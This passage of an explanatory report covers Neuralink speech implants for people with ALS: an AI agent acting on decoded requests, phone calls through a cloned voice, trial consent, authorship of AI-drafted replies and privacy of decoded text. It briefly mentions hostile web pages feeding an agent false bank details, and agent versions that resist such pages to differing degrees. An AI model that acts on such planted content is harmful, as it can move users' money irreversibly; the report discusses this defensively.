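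He would then check the drug, strength and quantity before the agent places the order. The log should include the order number, and the agent should remind him if no delivery arrives, because running out of a medicine can be as dangerous as receiving the wrong one. When the package arrives, a carer or pharmacist can compare it with the prescription. SpaceXAI advises against using Grok 4.6 for high-stakes medical or financial decisions without human oversight and expert checks. Choosing a substitute for an out-of-stock medicine would be such a decision, though repeating an existing prescription arguably is not.

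In a money transfer, the decoder can get the amount wrong, the agent can pick the wrong payee, and a hostile page can supply false bank details. Once the money has reached another account, Shock may not get it back, whoever is liable. The agent should therefore pay only people already on an approved list, with a daily limit that the bank enforces. Shock should confirm the name and amount with his eyes, a cursor or a button.

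For a large payment, he could complete the final step himself or have a second person approve it. A second person's approval protects him from the agent but gives that person power over his money, so he should be the one to decide whether the protection is worth it.

### How often the agent should ask

Designers disagree about how many of these questions an agent should ask its user. 新智元 values agents for the effort they save, and every confirmation reduces that saving. SpaceXAI's "Ask first" rules give more weight to preventing mistakes.

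Twenty confirmations a day at four seconds each take only 80 seconds, or about three minutes if the user has to speak each one and wait for the decoder. The physical effort and attention they require are more serious problems. Someone with ALS may tire after a few attempts to speak, and he has to stay near the screen if a question may appear five minutes into a task. Frequent questions can also feel patronising, because other computer users don't have to approve every video. If a carer answers the questions instead, the agent has not made the user more independent.

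The reason for the agent to ask Shock more often is that he can do little after a mistake. Another user might phone the bank within a minute, but Shock would have to make the call through the decoder that caused the problem. He is also more likely to need to make that call, because speech decoding adds errors that typing doesn't.

A rough rule is to ask when the expected saving exceeds the cost:

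p × q × L > c

Here p is the chance of a harmful error, q is the share of those errors the user catches when asked, L is the time it takes to fix an error, and c is the effort of asking, expressed as time. Suppose a video request goes wrong 10% of the time, the user catches 90% of the errors, and each would take 15 seconds to fix. Asking saves an average of 1.35 seconds of fixing, so it isn't worth the four seconds of effort it takes. If 3% of messages contain a harmful error that takes half an hour to sort out, and the user catches the same share, asking saves about 49 seconds on average and is clearly worthwhile.

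The value of q may fall as the agent asks more questions, because people who approve the same kind of box all day start to approve it without reading. Suppose Shock gives the agent 20 tasks a day, four of them serious, and 3% of the serious ones contain a harmful error. If the agent asks only about those four and he catches 90% of the errors, one gets through about every 83 days. If it asks about all 20 and he becomes so used to agreeing that he catches only half of the errors, one gets through about every 17 days.

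These figures are invented, and nobody has published how quickly implant users stop reading confirmations. The effort of answering each one might keep them alert for longer than other people, or make them give up sooner. Neuralink could find out by inserting errors into harmless practice requests and counting how many the user catches.

The agent should probably ask for confirmation rarely, but always before an action that the user can't reverse. Shock could then watch videos and search the web without being questioned, and would confirm once before sending a message, placing an order or making a payment. He should be able to change these settings, since he knows which mistakes would upset him most. But relaxing them should require a confirmation that doesn't go through the speech decoder. Otherwise, a single incorrectly decoded sentence could turn off the checks that protect him from later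 errors.

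## Making phone calls and writing on an iPhone

Neuralink's phone app, Bloom, lets Kenneth Shock make calls and write messages on his iPhone. He can take his time checking a request to Grok, but someone on the phone with him will wonder after a few seconds of silence whether the line has gone dead, and he can't take back a word once they have heard it. Writing is easier than calling because a message stays on his screen until he sends it.

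### How a decoded sentence gets into a call

According to Antipov, the implant picks up the brain activity that accompanies Shock's attempt to speak, software turns it into text, a synthetic voice reads the text aloud, and Bloom sends the sound into the call's audio channel. The person at the other end hears it as if someone had spoken into the iPhone.

The voice imitates Shock's own. According to Particle News, it comes from recordings made before ALS changed his speech. Voice-cloning software generally learns a person's pronunciation, pitch and rhythm from such recordings, and can then read out sentences they never recorded. Casey Harrell has a voice of this kind at UC Davis. People newly diagnosed with ALS have a good reason to record themselves while their speech is still clear enough to copy.

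Old recordings can't show what tone Shock intends for a new sentence. The same text, "You're a great cook", can be a compliment or a joke about burnt toast. The sample sentences that Card and colleagues published from Harrell's decoder have no question marks, so software reading them aloud would have to infer from the wording even whether a sentence is a question.

Without a direct link to the call, Shock would have to play the voice through a loudspeaker near the phone. The microphone would also pick up room echo, the television and anyone talking nearby. Phones also filter out background noise, which may cut off parts of a voice that comes from a speaker. Sending the sound straight into the call avoids these problems. Гоменюк, relying on Neuralink's post, reports that the sound quality was good for the listener. Küstür (2026), in *Neuralink, implantla üretilen sesi iPhone aramalarına taşıdı*,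 describes clear and consistent sound only as the company's aim, and notes that the company's posts include no measurements of accuracy, delay or long-term reliability.

The direct link's one drawback is that other people in the room may not hear the call, as they would over a loudspeaker. Shock's wife, Cheryl, might not know that Bloom had told the bank something Shock didn't mean. Captions on the phone would let both of them follow what Bloom was saying.

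### A call to Cheryl and a coffee

According to Neuralink's account, which 新智元 retells, Shock phoned Cheryl as soon as the engineers got the call feature working, with code they had written that morning. She laughed, and they teased each other. Phone calls had a special meaning for them because they had got to know each other that way.

Cheryl had advantages as a listener that a pharmacist or bank clerk would not. She knows how her husband talks, knew why he paused and could guess a word that came out wrong. Teasing her was still demanding, because a joke depends on tone and timing. An edited video can also leave out the pauses that would show how long she waited.

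Neuralink also says that its engineers took Shock to a noisy café, where he ordered a coffee through Bloom without anyone relaying his words. Background noise would confuse an ordinary voice assistant, but the implant doesn't use a microphone, although noise can still drown out the phone's speaker. A café is a good place to test whether other people's talk triggers unwanted output. The order was an easy test, because a barista can see the customer, repeat the order and replace a wrong drink.

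The outing is better evidence that the system is portable. Harrell's system runs on computers on a cart, connected by wires through his skin, and his carers need about 20 minutes a day to set it up. Shock had a wireless implant and a phone. He still needed help to get to the café, and 新智元 describes the engineers pushing him out of the house.

For Shock's calls to people who don't know him, the engineers tested an optional greeting that says he is using assistive technology. A stranger who hears a long pause and then a synthetic voice could easily mistake the call for a scam and hang up. The greeting makes that less likely, but it also reveals something about his health to every shop and restaurant he calls. Making it optional is the right choice, since he may not always want to use it and Cheryl doesn't need to hear it.

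### Writing in any app

Bloom's keyboard puts decoded words directly into whichever iPhone app is open, so Shock can write a note, answer a message or post on social media. 新智元 says that people with ALS can hardly use Apple's own on-screen keyboard or voice dictation. The keyboard needs accurate taps, and dictation needs clear speech. Harrell can also write in ordinary programs, but he selects a button to paste his decoded sentence into his computer, a step that Neuralink's keyboard removes. Neuralink's keyboard may not work in password boxes, because iPhones normally switch back to Apple's keyboard for them.

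When the decoder gets a word wrong, likely replacements appear above the keyboard and Shock picks one. Harrell's records suggest that one or two selections would often be enough to fix a sentence, if the right word was on the list. He corrected 23,566 sentences, which averaged between ten and eleven words, and changed 12.7% of the words in them, or about 1.3 words per sentence.

A list of single words is much less useful when the whole sentence is wrong. One of Harrell's failed sentences came out as "we were to understand or figure out in that moment". Repeating a sentence like that is probably quicker than correcting it.

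Harrell also left many mistakes alone. Of all his recorded sentences, the decoder got 53.3% completely right at the first attempt, and he corrected another 12.9%. So he fixed only about 28% of the sentences that contained a mistake:

12.9 / (100 − 53.3) ≈ 0.28

The true share is a little higher, because the total includes sentences from before he had the correction tool. He judged strictly, counting "cat" for "cats" as an error, and a family member can usually understand a sentence despite a wrong word ending. Still, judging by the figure, people seem to correct a sentence only when the mistake is worth the effort. More mistakes would be worth correcting in an email to an employer, and Shock would benefit most from a correction tool that takes very few selections.

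新智元 says Bloom uses Live Activities, an iPhone feature that shows an app's current status on the lock screen. Shock can see whether his implant is connected and start speaking without unlocking the phone or finding the app. The time saved could determine whether he joins a conversation, because the subject may have changed by the time someone has unlocked the phone for him.

The table lists the effort each feature saves and the steps it doesn't cover by itself.

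| Feature | Effort it saves | What may still need a hand, a cursor or a helper |
|---|---|---|
| Call audio | Placing a loudspeaker by the phone, or asking someone to pass on his words | Dialling, answering, muting and hanging up |
| Greeting | Explaining the voice in every call | Switching it on or off |
| Keyboard | Choosing letters one at a time, or pasting text | Opening the app, selecting the text box and pressing "Send" |
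| Suggested words | Deleting and rewriting a word | Selecting the replacement, or spelling a word that isn't listed |
| Lock-screen start | Unlocking the phone and opening Bloom | Waking the screen, and charging the phone and implant |

Neuralink may already have addressed some of the items in the last column. If Shock can select replacement words by thought, he could probably also press "Send" that way. 新智元 says he picked up the phone to call Cheryl, which may be a figure of speech or mean that he used his hand.

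### Why replies come late

Neuralink's text-first system took a few seconds to respond in March 2026. According to Particle News, the company was working to turn brain activity into voice in real time.

Much of the delay in such a system comes from waiting for the end of the sentence. Harrell's words appear on his screen one by one, but the voice reads them only when the sentence is finished. Waiting gives the language model the full context, so the words are more likely to be right. *Brain2Speech-Net* (2026), which presents a new design that skips the text, argues instead that every extra stage adds delay and passes its mistakes on to the next.

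A team at UC Davis published a much faster method in *Nature* in 2025. Every hundredth of a second, software estimates the sound the participant is trying to make directly from brain activity, and a voice synthesiser plays it. The sound comes out about one-fortieth of a second after the brain signal, according to Neurotech Reports' *BCI Competitors Race to Rack Up Human Participants* (2025). That is about as quickly as people hear their own voice when they speak. Sergey Stavisky, the study's senior author, said that decoding brain activity into text is like text messaging, while the new method is like a voice call.

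The streaming system in *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* processes brain activity in 80-millisecond pieces. Its delay of 1.12 seconds falls between the other two.

The table estimates how long a listener would wait after the user begins a reply. The estimates assume Neuralink's reported speed of 75 words a minute. For the systems that wait for a full sentence, they also assume the 1.2 seconds of processing measured with the newer UC Davis decoder.

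| When the voice starts | Reply of one word | Reply of ten words |
|---|---|---|
| After the sentence and six seconds of silence | 8 seconds | 15 seconds |
| After the sentence and two seconds of silence | 4 seconds | 11 seconds |
| After the sentence, when the user presses a button | 2 seconds | 9 seconds |
| During the sentence, in short pieces | 1.1 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
| Almost at once | 0.03 seconds | 0.03 seconds |

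Pressing the button is faster than waiting for silence because it signals the end of the sentence. Neuralink may have made Shock's replies easier but slower by removing the button. Keeping an optional "finished" control, operated by eye or cursor, would let him choose between ease and speed.

The instant voice is much harder to understand. Listeners understood almost 60% of the words, compared with 4% when the participant spoke without the system. When they could choose among six possible sentences, they picked the right one 94% of the time, but listeners on a real call don't have such a list. Neuralink's reported text error rate of 5.8% isn't directly comparable, because listeners can also mishear a synthetic voice. Still, a slower, clearer voice is better for a call about an appointment or an address.

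Mistakes may be easier to catch with the instant voice, because a listener who hears an unclear sound will ask "Sorry?" but has no reason to question a wrong word in a fluent sentence. The participant could also say words that were new to the system, make short interjections, stress a word and raise his pitch for a question, all of which a couple needs for teasing each other. A phone app could in principle use both methods, with an instant "mm-hm" to show that the user is listening and a text-based voice for full sentences.

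Delay affects the speaker too. *From Neurons to Conversation* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2026) explains that people use the sound of their own voice to control their speech, and that late feedback can make a speech BCI harder to control. If Bloom plays Shock's last sentence in the room while he is already attempting the next, it may distract him. Captions would probably distract him less.

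Neuralink's call followed a similar one by a Paradromics participant. On 14 September 2026 Paradromics announced that its first participant, a Michigan woman in her sixties with a motor neuron disease, had talked to her grandchildren in a live phone call. She asked them questions and answered theirs in synthetic speech. Paradromics calls this real-time communication, but it describes the system as decoding her brain activity into language, which it returns as text and speech. "Real time" may therefore include a pause, and the company doesn't say how long any pause lasted.

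The announcement quotes two things she said through the system in the same period, 27 words in all, and reports that the decoder got every word right. A decoder with Neuralink's reported error rate would get all 27 right about one time in five, and Paradromics could choose which sentences to publish. Her call is better evidence that a family can converse this way than that Paradromics has the more accurate decoder.

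### When a call goes wrong

The most predictable problem is a long silence, after which Shock will hear "Hello? Are you there?" or find that the other person has hung up. The greeting could include a request to allow ten seconds for an answer, and Bloom could play "One moment" as soon as it detects that he is trying to speak. Neither would help with an automated phone menu that hangs up after five seconds, so in those cases he would do better to write to the company or have someone else get through the menu.

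Interruptions are harder to deal with because a late answer can seem to be a reply to the wrong question. If Cheryl asks, "Shall I make soup?" and, hearing nothing, adds, "Or are you not hungry?", Shock's "yes" to the soup will sound as if he means he isn't hungry. He will notice when her next remark makes no sense. "Yes, soup" would avoid the confusion with one more word, and callers can help by asking one question at a time. If both start talking at once, Shock needs a way to pause the voice and replay the sentence so he doesn't have to produce it again.

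The keyboard's suggestions can't fix a wrong word that the voice has already spoken. Bloom could offer one setting for calls that speaks each sentence immediately, which suits a chat with Cheryl, and another that shows the sentence and waits for approval, which suits a call to a doctor. If a mistake still gets through, he can say "Correction" and rephrase the sentence, since the decoder may make the same mistake if he repeats the same words. He should ask the other person to read back any date, dose or amount of money.

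Speech can also reach a call by accident, including noise such as output triggered by a cough. *Full‐Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain‐Computer Interfaces* reports that the UC Davis instant voice suppressed unwanted speech while the participant coughed or made other sounds and while people talked nearby.

A remark that Shock means for someone else is harder to handle. If he turns to a carer during a call and says, "She never stops talking," the software correctly detects and decodes his speech, and the caller hears it. The caller could also hear a request that begins with "Hey Neuralink." He has to mute the call before he says either, so he needs a mute button that he can work without speaking and a clear sign on the screen when his words are going into the call.

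If the implant's Bluetooth link drops or either battery runs out, the call can stay open, and the other person may mistake the silence for an ordinary pause. Only Shock can see the connection status, which appears on his lock screen. Because the phone is still working, Bloom could tell the other person, "My device has disconnected. Please stay on the line or send me a text." If the phone network fails instead, the implant stays connected, and Shock can write a message to send later.

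He also needs another way to communicate if the implant stays offline, and that backup may not last. *Longevity of a Brain-Computer Interface for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* (Vansteensel, Leinders and colleagues, 2024) describes a person with advanced ALS who used an earlier communication implant at home for seven years. The person relied on it more as they gradually lost control of their eye tracker. After six years they began to use the implant less, and they stopped when it became unreliable. There was no sign of a technical fault, but the brain signals had weakened. Shock and his carers should therefore practise with the backup regularly and change it if it no longer works well.

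Emergency calls combine all these problems, and none of the reported home tests included one. If a dispatcher asks five questions and each answer takes ten seconds to arrive, the delay alone would add 50 seconds to the call. One wrong word could send the ambulance to another street. If Shock's breathing is failing, he may also be unable to produce the brain signals the decoder needs.

The first message should not depend on the decoder. Shock and Cheryl could record his name, address, diagnosis and usual equipment in advance, along with a request for yes-or-no questions. He could start the call with an eye tracker or any switch he can still press, and the same switch should sound an alarm in the house. They can test the setup by calling a relative. If the relative doesn't hear the whole message, or nobody responds to the alarm, he should not be alone with the phone as his only way to get help.

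## Consent, authorship and private data

Kenneth Shock agreed to brain surgery months before Neuralink's engineers wrote the code that lets him start Grok. The system needs his consent to the surgery and the trial, to each important feature that engineers add later, and to each action the agent takes. He could have agreed to the operation without wanting an AI agent on his computer, and he could want the agent without asking for every message it might send.

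Consent to the trial covers risks to the participant's body, such as bleeding and infection, and the use of his brain recordings. Consent to the Grok feature covers other risks, because an agent may read his email and send screenshots to a company that has no part in his medical care. The agent may also need his consent to individual actions many times a day, and for serious actions a confirmation screen is the practical way to get it.

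Shock should be able to withdraw each consent without losing the others. If refusing Grok meant giving up his synthetic voice, his agreement to Grok would mean little. No published account suggests that Neuralink set such a condition.

Leaving the trial itself is harder. In its 2023 guidance on informed consent, the FDA tells researchers to explain what happens to people who withdraw, including any harm from stopping early. A VOICE participant could lose the ability to speak through the implant. The FDA also asks researchers to describe the circumstances in which the sponsor could remove someone, rather than just state that it may do so at any time. Participants need the same detail about the planned end of the study, which FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT07224256* gives as 31 October 2028. Someone who has talked to his family through an implant for two years needs to know whether it will keep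 working after the study ends.

### Adding a feature during a trial

A company testing an unapproved device on people in the United States has to follow an investigational plan, which covers the device, the study procedures and the consent materials. It normally needs FDA approval before changing the plan, and may also need approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that protects research participants. The federal rule, *§ 812.35 Supplemental applications* (eCFR), sets out the exceptions.

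| Change | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| A significant change in the device's design or basic principles of operation | Get FDA approval first |
| A smaller change to the device, in response to information from the trial | Notify the FDA within five working days afterwards |
| A change in study procedures that doesn't affect the validity of the data, the balance of risk and benefit, the scientific soundness of the plan or participants' rights, safety or welfare | Notify the FDA within five working days afterwards |
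| A minor change to monitoring or consent materials, within similar limits | Include it in the annual report |
| A departure from the plan to protect a participant in an emergency | Act, then report it within five working days |

The company is the first to judge which row applies. FDA's *Changes or Modifications During the Conduct of a Clinical Investigation* (2001) advises it to start with a risk analysis. If the analysis finds a new type of risk, the company needs approval in advance. Otherwise, it must still support its decision with test results, published research or other credible information. The guidance covers changes to software and the patient's interface, which can be minor or significant.

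One of its examples is a change in the diameter of a catheter's inner channel. The company can make that change without prior approval if tests show that the catheter still meets its design requirements. If the tests show that the change compromised the intended flow, the company must adjust the design or apply for approval.

By this logic, a list of replacement words on Shock's keyboard looks like a small change. Automatic speech detection is harder to classify, since it can output words he meant to keep private. The Grok trigger seems to add a new type of risk, because a decoding error that previously produced a wrong sentence could now make the agent delete a file or place an order.

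Neuralink could argue that Grok isn't part of its device. The implant still produces text, Shock could have pasted the same text into any AI service, and the FDA doesn't supervise every program a trial participant opens. That argument is fair for Grok but much weaker for the software that recognises "Hey Neuralink" and passes on the request, because Neuralink built that software and connected it to the decoder.

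The speed of the 72-hour session doesn't show that anyone broke the rules. VOICE is an early feasibility study, a small trial of a device whose design may still change. According to RegDesk, a consultancy, the FDA lets such studies make a wider range of changes than other trials and notify it afterwards. A company can also seek advance approval for changes it expects to make, conditional on successful non-clinical tests. Neuralink may have obtained such approval before its engineers arrived at Shock's house.

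Public sources don't show how the Grok feature was reviewed, or whether the FDA or an IRB saw it before Shock used it. The FDA generally keeps applications for investigational devices confidential, so the lack of a public record is weak evidence either way. Neuralink could clear this up by naming the review procedure it used and saying when, if ever, an IRB saw the feature.

A regulator's approval would not replace Shock's own consent. In its consent guidance, the FDA asks researchers to promise to tell participants about any significant new findings that might change their willingness to continue, and it especially encourages this for first-in-human devices. When such findings appear, the IRB should consider whether to contact people already enrolled. A new feature isn't strictly a "finding", but the reason for telling participants about it is the same.

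A consent form's warning about "currently unforeseeable" risks is not enough either, because it covers only harms that nobody can yet describe. Engineers who connect an agent to a decoder can already describe most of the likely harms, so they should describe them to Shock.

### Asking someone who answers through the device

When Neuralink's software decodes a user's answer as "yes", that is usually good evidence of what he wants. It is poor evidence of whether he trusts the software, because the software itself produced the "yes". Neuralink also has an interest in the answer.

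The FDA normally requires a signed and dated consent form. It accepts electronic signatures and allows the consent discussion to take place by phone or video if the method can confirm who is signing. A phone call alone can't document consent when the rules require it in writing. Someone who can't hold a pen therefore needs a signing method they can control themselves.

The safest way to ask for consent to a new feature is through a channel that doesn't use the implant. Many people with ALS can select letters with an eye tracker, look at letters on a transparent board, or answer yes and no with agreed eye movements. These methods are slow, but consent doesn't have to be quick.

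Repeating a question catches slips. Suppose a yes-or-no signal is misread 5% of the time, and the researcher accepts consent only after three matching answers. If the errors are independent, someone who means "no" would appear to consent about once in 8,000 times:

0.05³ = 0.000125

Someone who means "yes" would give three matching answers about 86% of the time (0.95³), so roughly one willing person in seven would have to repeat the questions, which is a small burden. But errors may not be independent. A signal stuck on "yes" would pass all three questions, so at least one should be reversed, such as "Do you want Grok to stay off?" An open question is better still. If Shock can spell out that Grok may see his email and that he can turn it off, he shows more understanding than he could by repeatedly answering "yes".

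新智元 describes the engineers moving into Shock's home and eating with his family. Most people would find it hard to say no to guests who had just worked three days and nights for them, particularly if those guests also maintained their only means of speaking fluently. Still, the visit probably helped Shock understand the feature better than a consent form could, since he tried it and helped to change it. Someone from outside Neuralink could ask for his consent again a week later, after the engineers have left.

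He should be asked again whenever the agent gains access to a new kind of account or another company starts receiving his data. A new version of Grok may also justify asking again, because the versions differ so much in how well they resist hostile web pages. A review every few months would catch changes that nobody thought to mention.

Advance instructions cover times when he can't answer. He could record which features should turn off if his signals become unreliable, who may read the agent's log, and whether anyone may use his cloned voice after his death. He could also choose a person to make decisions if he can no longer make them. These instructions should not allow the agent to guess what he would have wanted at a particular moment.

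A carer can hold the letter board, describe what happened during the day and stop the agent. Carers shouldn't answer for the user just because they are quicker. They also have their own interests, since an agent may save a tired spouse hours of work or let the spouse read messages the user would rather keep private. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's summary of the FDA guidance, a physical disability alone doesn't mean someone needs a legal representative to consent, unless state or local law requires one.

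### Cognitive change in ALS

ALS can affect thinking as well as movement. Reviews usually estimate that about half of people with ALS show some change in cognition or behaviour when tested, and that 10% to 15% have frontotemporal dementia, which affects judgement, behaviour and language. Milder changes include difficulty with planning, trouble finding words, and apathy. A 2018 study of 161 people with ALS by Crockford and colleagues found such changes more often at later stages of the disease.

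These figures are a reason to offer testing and repeat it, but not to assume that a particular person can't decide. Roughly half of people with ALS show no such change, and many of those who do can still make the decision they face. No public account suggests that Shock has any cognitive impairment.

Doctors assess a person's capacity to make a specific decision. The person has to understand the information, see how it applies to them, weigh the options and communicate a choice. ALS can take away speech without affecting the other three abilities. Someone might be able to decide whether Grok may play videos but need help with a complicated agreement about bank access.

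Ordinary cognitive tests can make a physically disabled person look cognitively impaired. Someone who needs ten seconds to produce each word will do badly when asked for as many words as possible in a minute. The Edinburgh Cognitive and Behavioural ALS Screen, designed for people with ALS, corrects for slow speech or writing in its word-production tasks.

A speech implant could cause the opposite problem by hiding a change. The decoder's language model tends to produce fluent sentences and may replace the odd word choices that would alert a doctor. A reply Grok wrote from a few notes would hide even more. Assessors should therefore see some answers the user has spelled out letter by letter, with prediction turned off. These answers would also give them a baseline for later tests.

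People who expect to lose capacity should consider choosing a representative early, according to Perkins Coie's account of the guidance. The FDA also wants people with impaired capacity to stay involved as far as they can and wish to. If Shock could no longer judge a financial risk, his dislike of having an agent read his messages would still count.

### Who wrote Bradford Smith's replies?

Bradford Smith, the third person to receive Neuralink's implant, has ALS and can't speak. In spring 2025 he wrote "I am typing this with my brain" on X, Musk's social network, and invited questions. In one answer he described learning to move the cursor, which at first behaved like a "drunk mouse". The answer contained several em dashes, which some readers take as a sign of AI writing.

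When MIT Technology Review, which first reported the case, asked Smith about using Grok, he said he had given Grok some text and asked it to turn that into full answers. "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft," he said, as quoted in Tangermann's *Nonverbal Neuralink Patient Is Using Brain Implant and Grok to Generate Replies*.

Eran Klein, a neurologist at the University of Washington, told MIT Technology Review that speed and accuracy trade off against each other. Adding AI to a BCI can make communication much faster, but the extra words come from the AI. They may be true and well written but not what the user would have said.

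Smith responds to this worry by saying that he chose and approved the words. Politicians use speechwriters, and many people without disabilities send emails that an AI drafted. They are responsible for what they say or send, and few readers ask whether they typed each word. It would be unfair to hold Smith to a stricter standard because he has an implant.

His defence is convincing about responsibility, but less so about whether the words express what he meant, because approving a draft takes far less effort than replacing it. Suppose a user types eight words a minute. Writing a 40-word reply takes him five minutes, and accepting a draft takes five seconds. He may accept a draft that is close enough, even if he would have written something different had writing been easy. If he did this over hundreds of messages, his friends would get a slightly wrong impression of him.

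When a friend wanted ideas for a girlfriend who loves horses, Smith picked an AI suggestion to give her a bouquet of carrots. He told MIT Technology Review that he found it creative and funny. The idea wasn't his, but choosing it still showed his sense of humour, and he openly said where it came from. A person who says little because every word takes effort also gives friends a distorted picture.

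Readers of his X posts had a more specific reason to want to know about Grok's help, because they were asking what it was like to use the implant. They got a reply described as typed "straight from my brain", and could easily have taken its fluent paragraphs as a sample of what the BCI could produce. A short note that Grok had expanded his text would have prevented this. In private conversation he should decide whether to mention the help, much as Shock can choose whether to use the greeting on calls.

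Software can reduce the pressure to accept a draft by keeping the user's original notes beside it, marking facts and opinions that the notes don't contain, and making "shorter, just my words" as easy to select as "send". If a user almost never rejects a draft, either the drafts are excellent or rejecting them is too much work. Comparing a few drafts with replies the user writes without help would show which.

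A user's feeling of control isn't enough to establish authorship. In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, Evans, Gale, Schurger and Blanke (2015) had people operate a brain-computer interface and sometimes altered the on-screen result. Participants usually felt less in control when the result didn't match their decoded brain activity. But when the change corrected a poorly controlled action, they could still feel strongly in control, and sometimes the feeling grew with the size of the correction.

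People may feel that they did something when software did part of it. The experiment involved simple actions, whereas a paragraph or an online order gives a user much more to inspect. Even so, asking "Did that feel like you?" would be a poor test of an agent. A better test would be to ask users what they wanted before showing them the result, and then compare the two.

The October prototype extends the question of authorship from words to actions. If Shock asks Grok to play some music, Grok chooses the song, which hardly matters. But if he asks it to thank everyone who came to visit, Grok may decide who gets a message and how warm each one should be. Those choices are part of his relationships, and he may want to make them himself even when Grok makes them well.

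### What independence means to users

Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first participant, spent eight years in a wheelchair after an accident and depended on his family for most things. "I just draw in resources, and give nothing out," he told Vance. He worried less about surgeons opening his skull than about how much it would hurt his mother if something went wrong. He wanted to play games, send texts and shop without help, and he liked the idea that being experimented on might help other people.

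As Vance points out, the first implant would also be the worst the company ever made. Arbaugh could accept its limits because he also valued helping to develop it, which doesn't suggest a desperate patient who would agree to anything. An ethics committee that considered only medical benefit would miss much of what he hoped to gain.

Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, reports that Casey Harrell works full time and uses his implant without researchers present. He still needs 20 minutes of help a day from carers to set it up, but he doesn't need someone beside him whenever he wants to speak.

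Smith edits videos on his laptop by moving the cursor with his thoughts, and narrates them in a clone of his old voice. 新智元 reports that Shock often says ALS is terrible but his life isn't. These examples don't prove that an agent is safe, but they are reasons not to treat users mainly as people who need protection.

Disability advocates have long argued that protection can do harm. Robert Perske, who worked with people with intellectual disabilities, wrote in 1972 about the "dignity of risk", arguing that people who never get the chance to make a mistake can't lead ordinary lives. A non-disabled adult can let an AI agent book a bad hotel without anyone's permission. On this view, Shock should have the same freedom, and the people around him should focus on making sure he understands the risk and can stop the agent.

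Ethicists who urge caution can accept all of this and still worry that a choice may be less free when the alternative is silence and the company offering the choice also controls the user's voice. A user may accept terms he dislikes because he can't take his implant to another company. He may also stop complaining in public if he fears, rightly or wrongly, that doing so will make engineers slower to help him.

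The case of Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, shows how serious this dependence can become. In 2010 she joined a trial of a brain implant that warned her of seizures, and she came to feel that it was part of her. After the company, NeuroVista, ran out of money, surgeons removed the device although she wanted to keep it. The ethicist Frederic Gilbert, who interviewed her, has used her case to argue that trials need to plan for how losing an implant affects a person.

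An agent also makes some of a user's dependence harder to see. A user who needed his wife to order groceries now needs Grok, a working account and a company that keeps supporting the connection between Grok and the implant. Many users will still be much better off, since they can ask Grok for something at midnight without waking anyone. They would be safer if they could switch agents, keep using the decoder without one, and know well in advance when support will end.

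The users' argument seems stronger on everyday risks. Shock can judge better than an ethicist whether the time he saves is worth an occasional wrong video or clumsy message. The cautions matter more when he can't see the risk or act on it alone, such as a hidden use of his data or a company's decision to shut down a service.

### Who could receive the data

The system handles several kinds of private information, some of which is sent farther than the rest. The table shows where each kind would probably go, based on what Neuralink and Grok's maker, SpaceXAI, have disclosed about their products.

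| Data | Who needs it | Who else may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain recordings | The phone or computer that runs the decoder | Neuralink, the trial's doctors, and regulators who inspect the trial |
| Decoded text | Bloom, and any app in which Shock writes | Neuralink, if it collects logs, and SpaceXAI for requests to Grok |
| Screen contents | The agent's model, probably in a data centre | Other AI companies, if the agent passes them part of the task |
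| Passwords | The website or app he signs in to | A carer who types them, or an intruder who reaches saved sign-ins |

Grok can work without the brain recordings, and no published account describes Neuralink sending them to SpaceXAI. Neuralink needs them to train and repair the decoder. Recordings paired with the correct text are also among the most valuable data it owns, because they could help it build better decoders for future users. Shock may be glad to contribute, but he should know how long Neuralink keeps the recordings and what else it may do with them.

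Leaving the trial wouldn't erase the participant's existing recordings. He can stop further collection, but under FDA policy, researchers keep the data they collected before a participant withdrew, so that withdrawals don't distort the results. His consent to recording is therefore harder to reverse than his consent to Grok, which he could end by disconnecting his accounts.

A screenshot can show things unrelated to the user's request. If Shock asks Grok to reply to his daughter, the screenshot may also include a message from a friend who never agreed to let an AI company see it. Giving the agent access to one window instead of the whole screen would solve much of this problem.

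A decoder might turn a silently spoken password into text and save it in a log. Face recognition on the phone avoids this, and so do passkeys, which let a device prove who the user is without a password. However, a carer who knows the phone's passcode can still get into many of the same accounts.

For a trial participant, the consent form and its privacy authorisation matter more than the policy on Neuralink's website. Neuralink has not published the form for VOICE. SpaceXAI's obligations depend on how the engineers connected Grok. In 2025, consumers could opt out of having their Grok chats used for training, while developers who paid for direct access to the models got stronger terms. The company promised not to train on these developers' data without permission and to delete their requests after 30 days.

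If similar terms applied in October 2026, connecting through developer access would probably have better protected Shock's data from use in training. But Neuralink, as the customer, would have controlled the settings, and Shock would have had to ask the company to change or delete anything. With his own Grok account, he could do that himself if someone showed him where the setting was.

Deletion terms don't protect users from every leak. In August 2025, Forbes reported that search engines had listed more than 370,000 Grok conversations, because the "share" button created public web pages without clearly warning users. Someone who dictates most of his private life through a decoder has more to lose from such a mistake than someone who uses Grok occasionally.

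### Whether decoded text is neural data

At least four US states have added brain data to their privacy laws. None of their definitions of brain data mentions decoded speech by name, so the last column of the table is an interpretation.

| State and year of law | What it protects | Would it cover decoded text? |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 | Data from measuring the nervous system, if a company uses it or intends to use it to identify someone | Usually not, because a speech decoder isn't meant to identify anyone |
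| California, 2024 | Information generated by measuring the nervous system, unless it comes from non-neural information | Arguably, because the decoder generates the text from brain activity |
| Montana, 2025 | Data from neurotechnology, under the state's genetic privacy law | Arguably |
| Connecticut, 2025 | Information generated by measuring the central nervous system | Arguably |

The case for legally protecting decoded text along with the brain recording is that the text wouldn't exist without the recording. The text can also reveal far more than the raw signal, which almost nobody could read without the decoder, so a law that covered only the signal would leave the more revealing data unprotected.

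But if Shock emails his landlord through the implant, the words look the same as words his wife typed. It would make little sense for the landlord to hold regulated brain data without knowing it. A workable rule would protect text inside the decoder, its logs and any automatic copy, and treat words the user deliberately sends as ordinary correspondence. Inner speech that the decoder picks up by accident should get the strongest protection, since the user never chose to express it.

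A request to Grok falls between these cases. Shock intends to send the request, but he doesn't necessarily intend SpaceXAI to keep it or learn from it. The request may count as health data if it mentions a medicine or an appointment, even if it isn't neural data, and several state laws protect health data separately.

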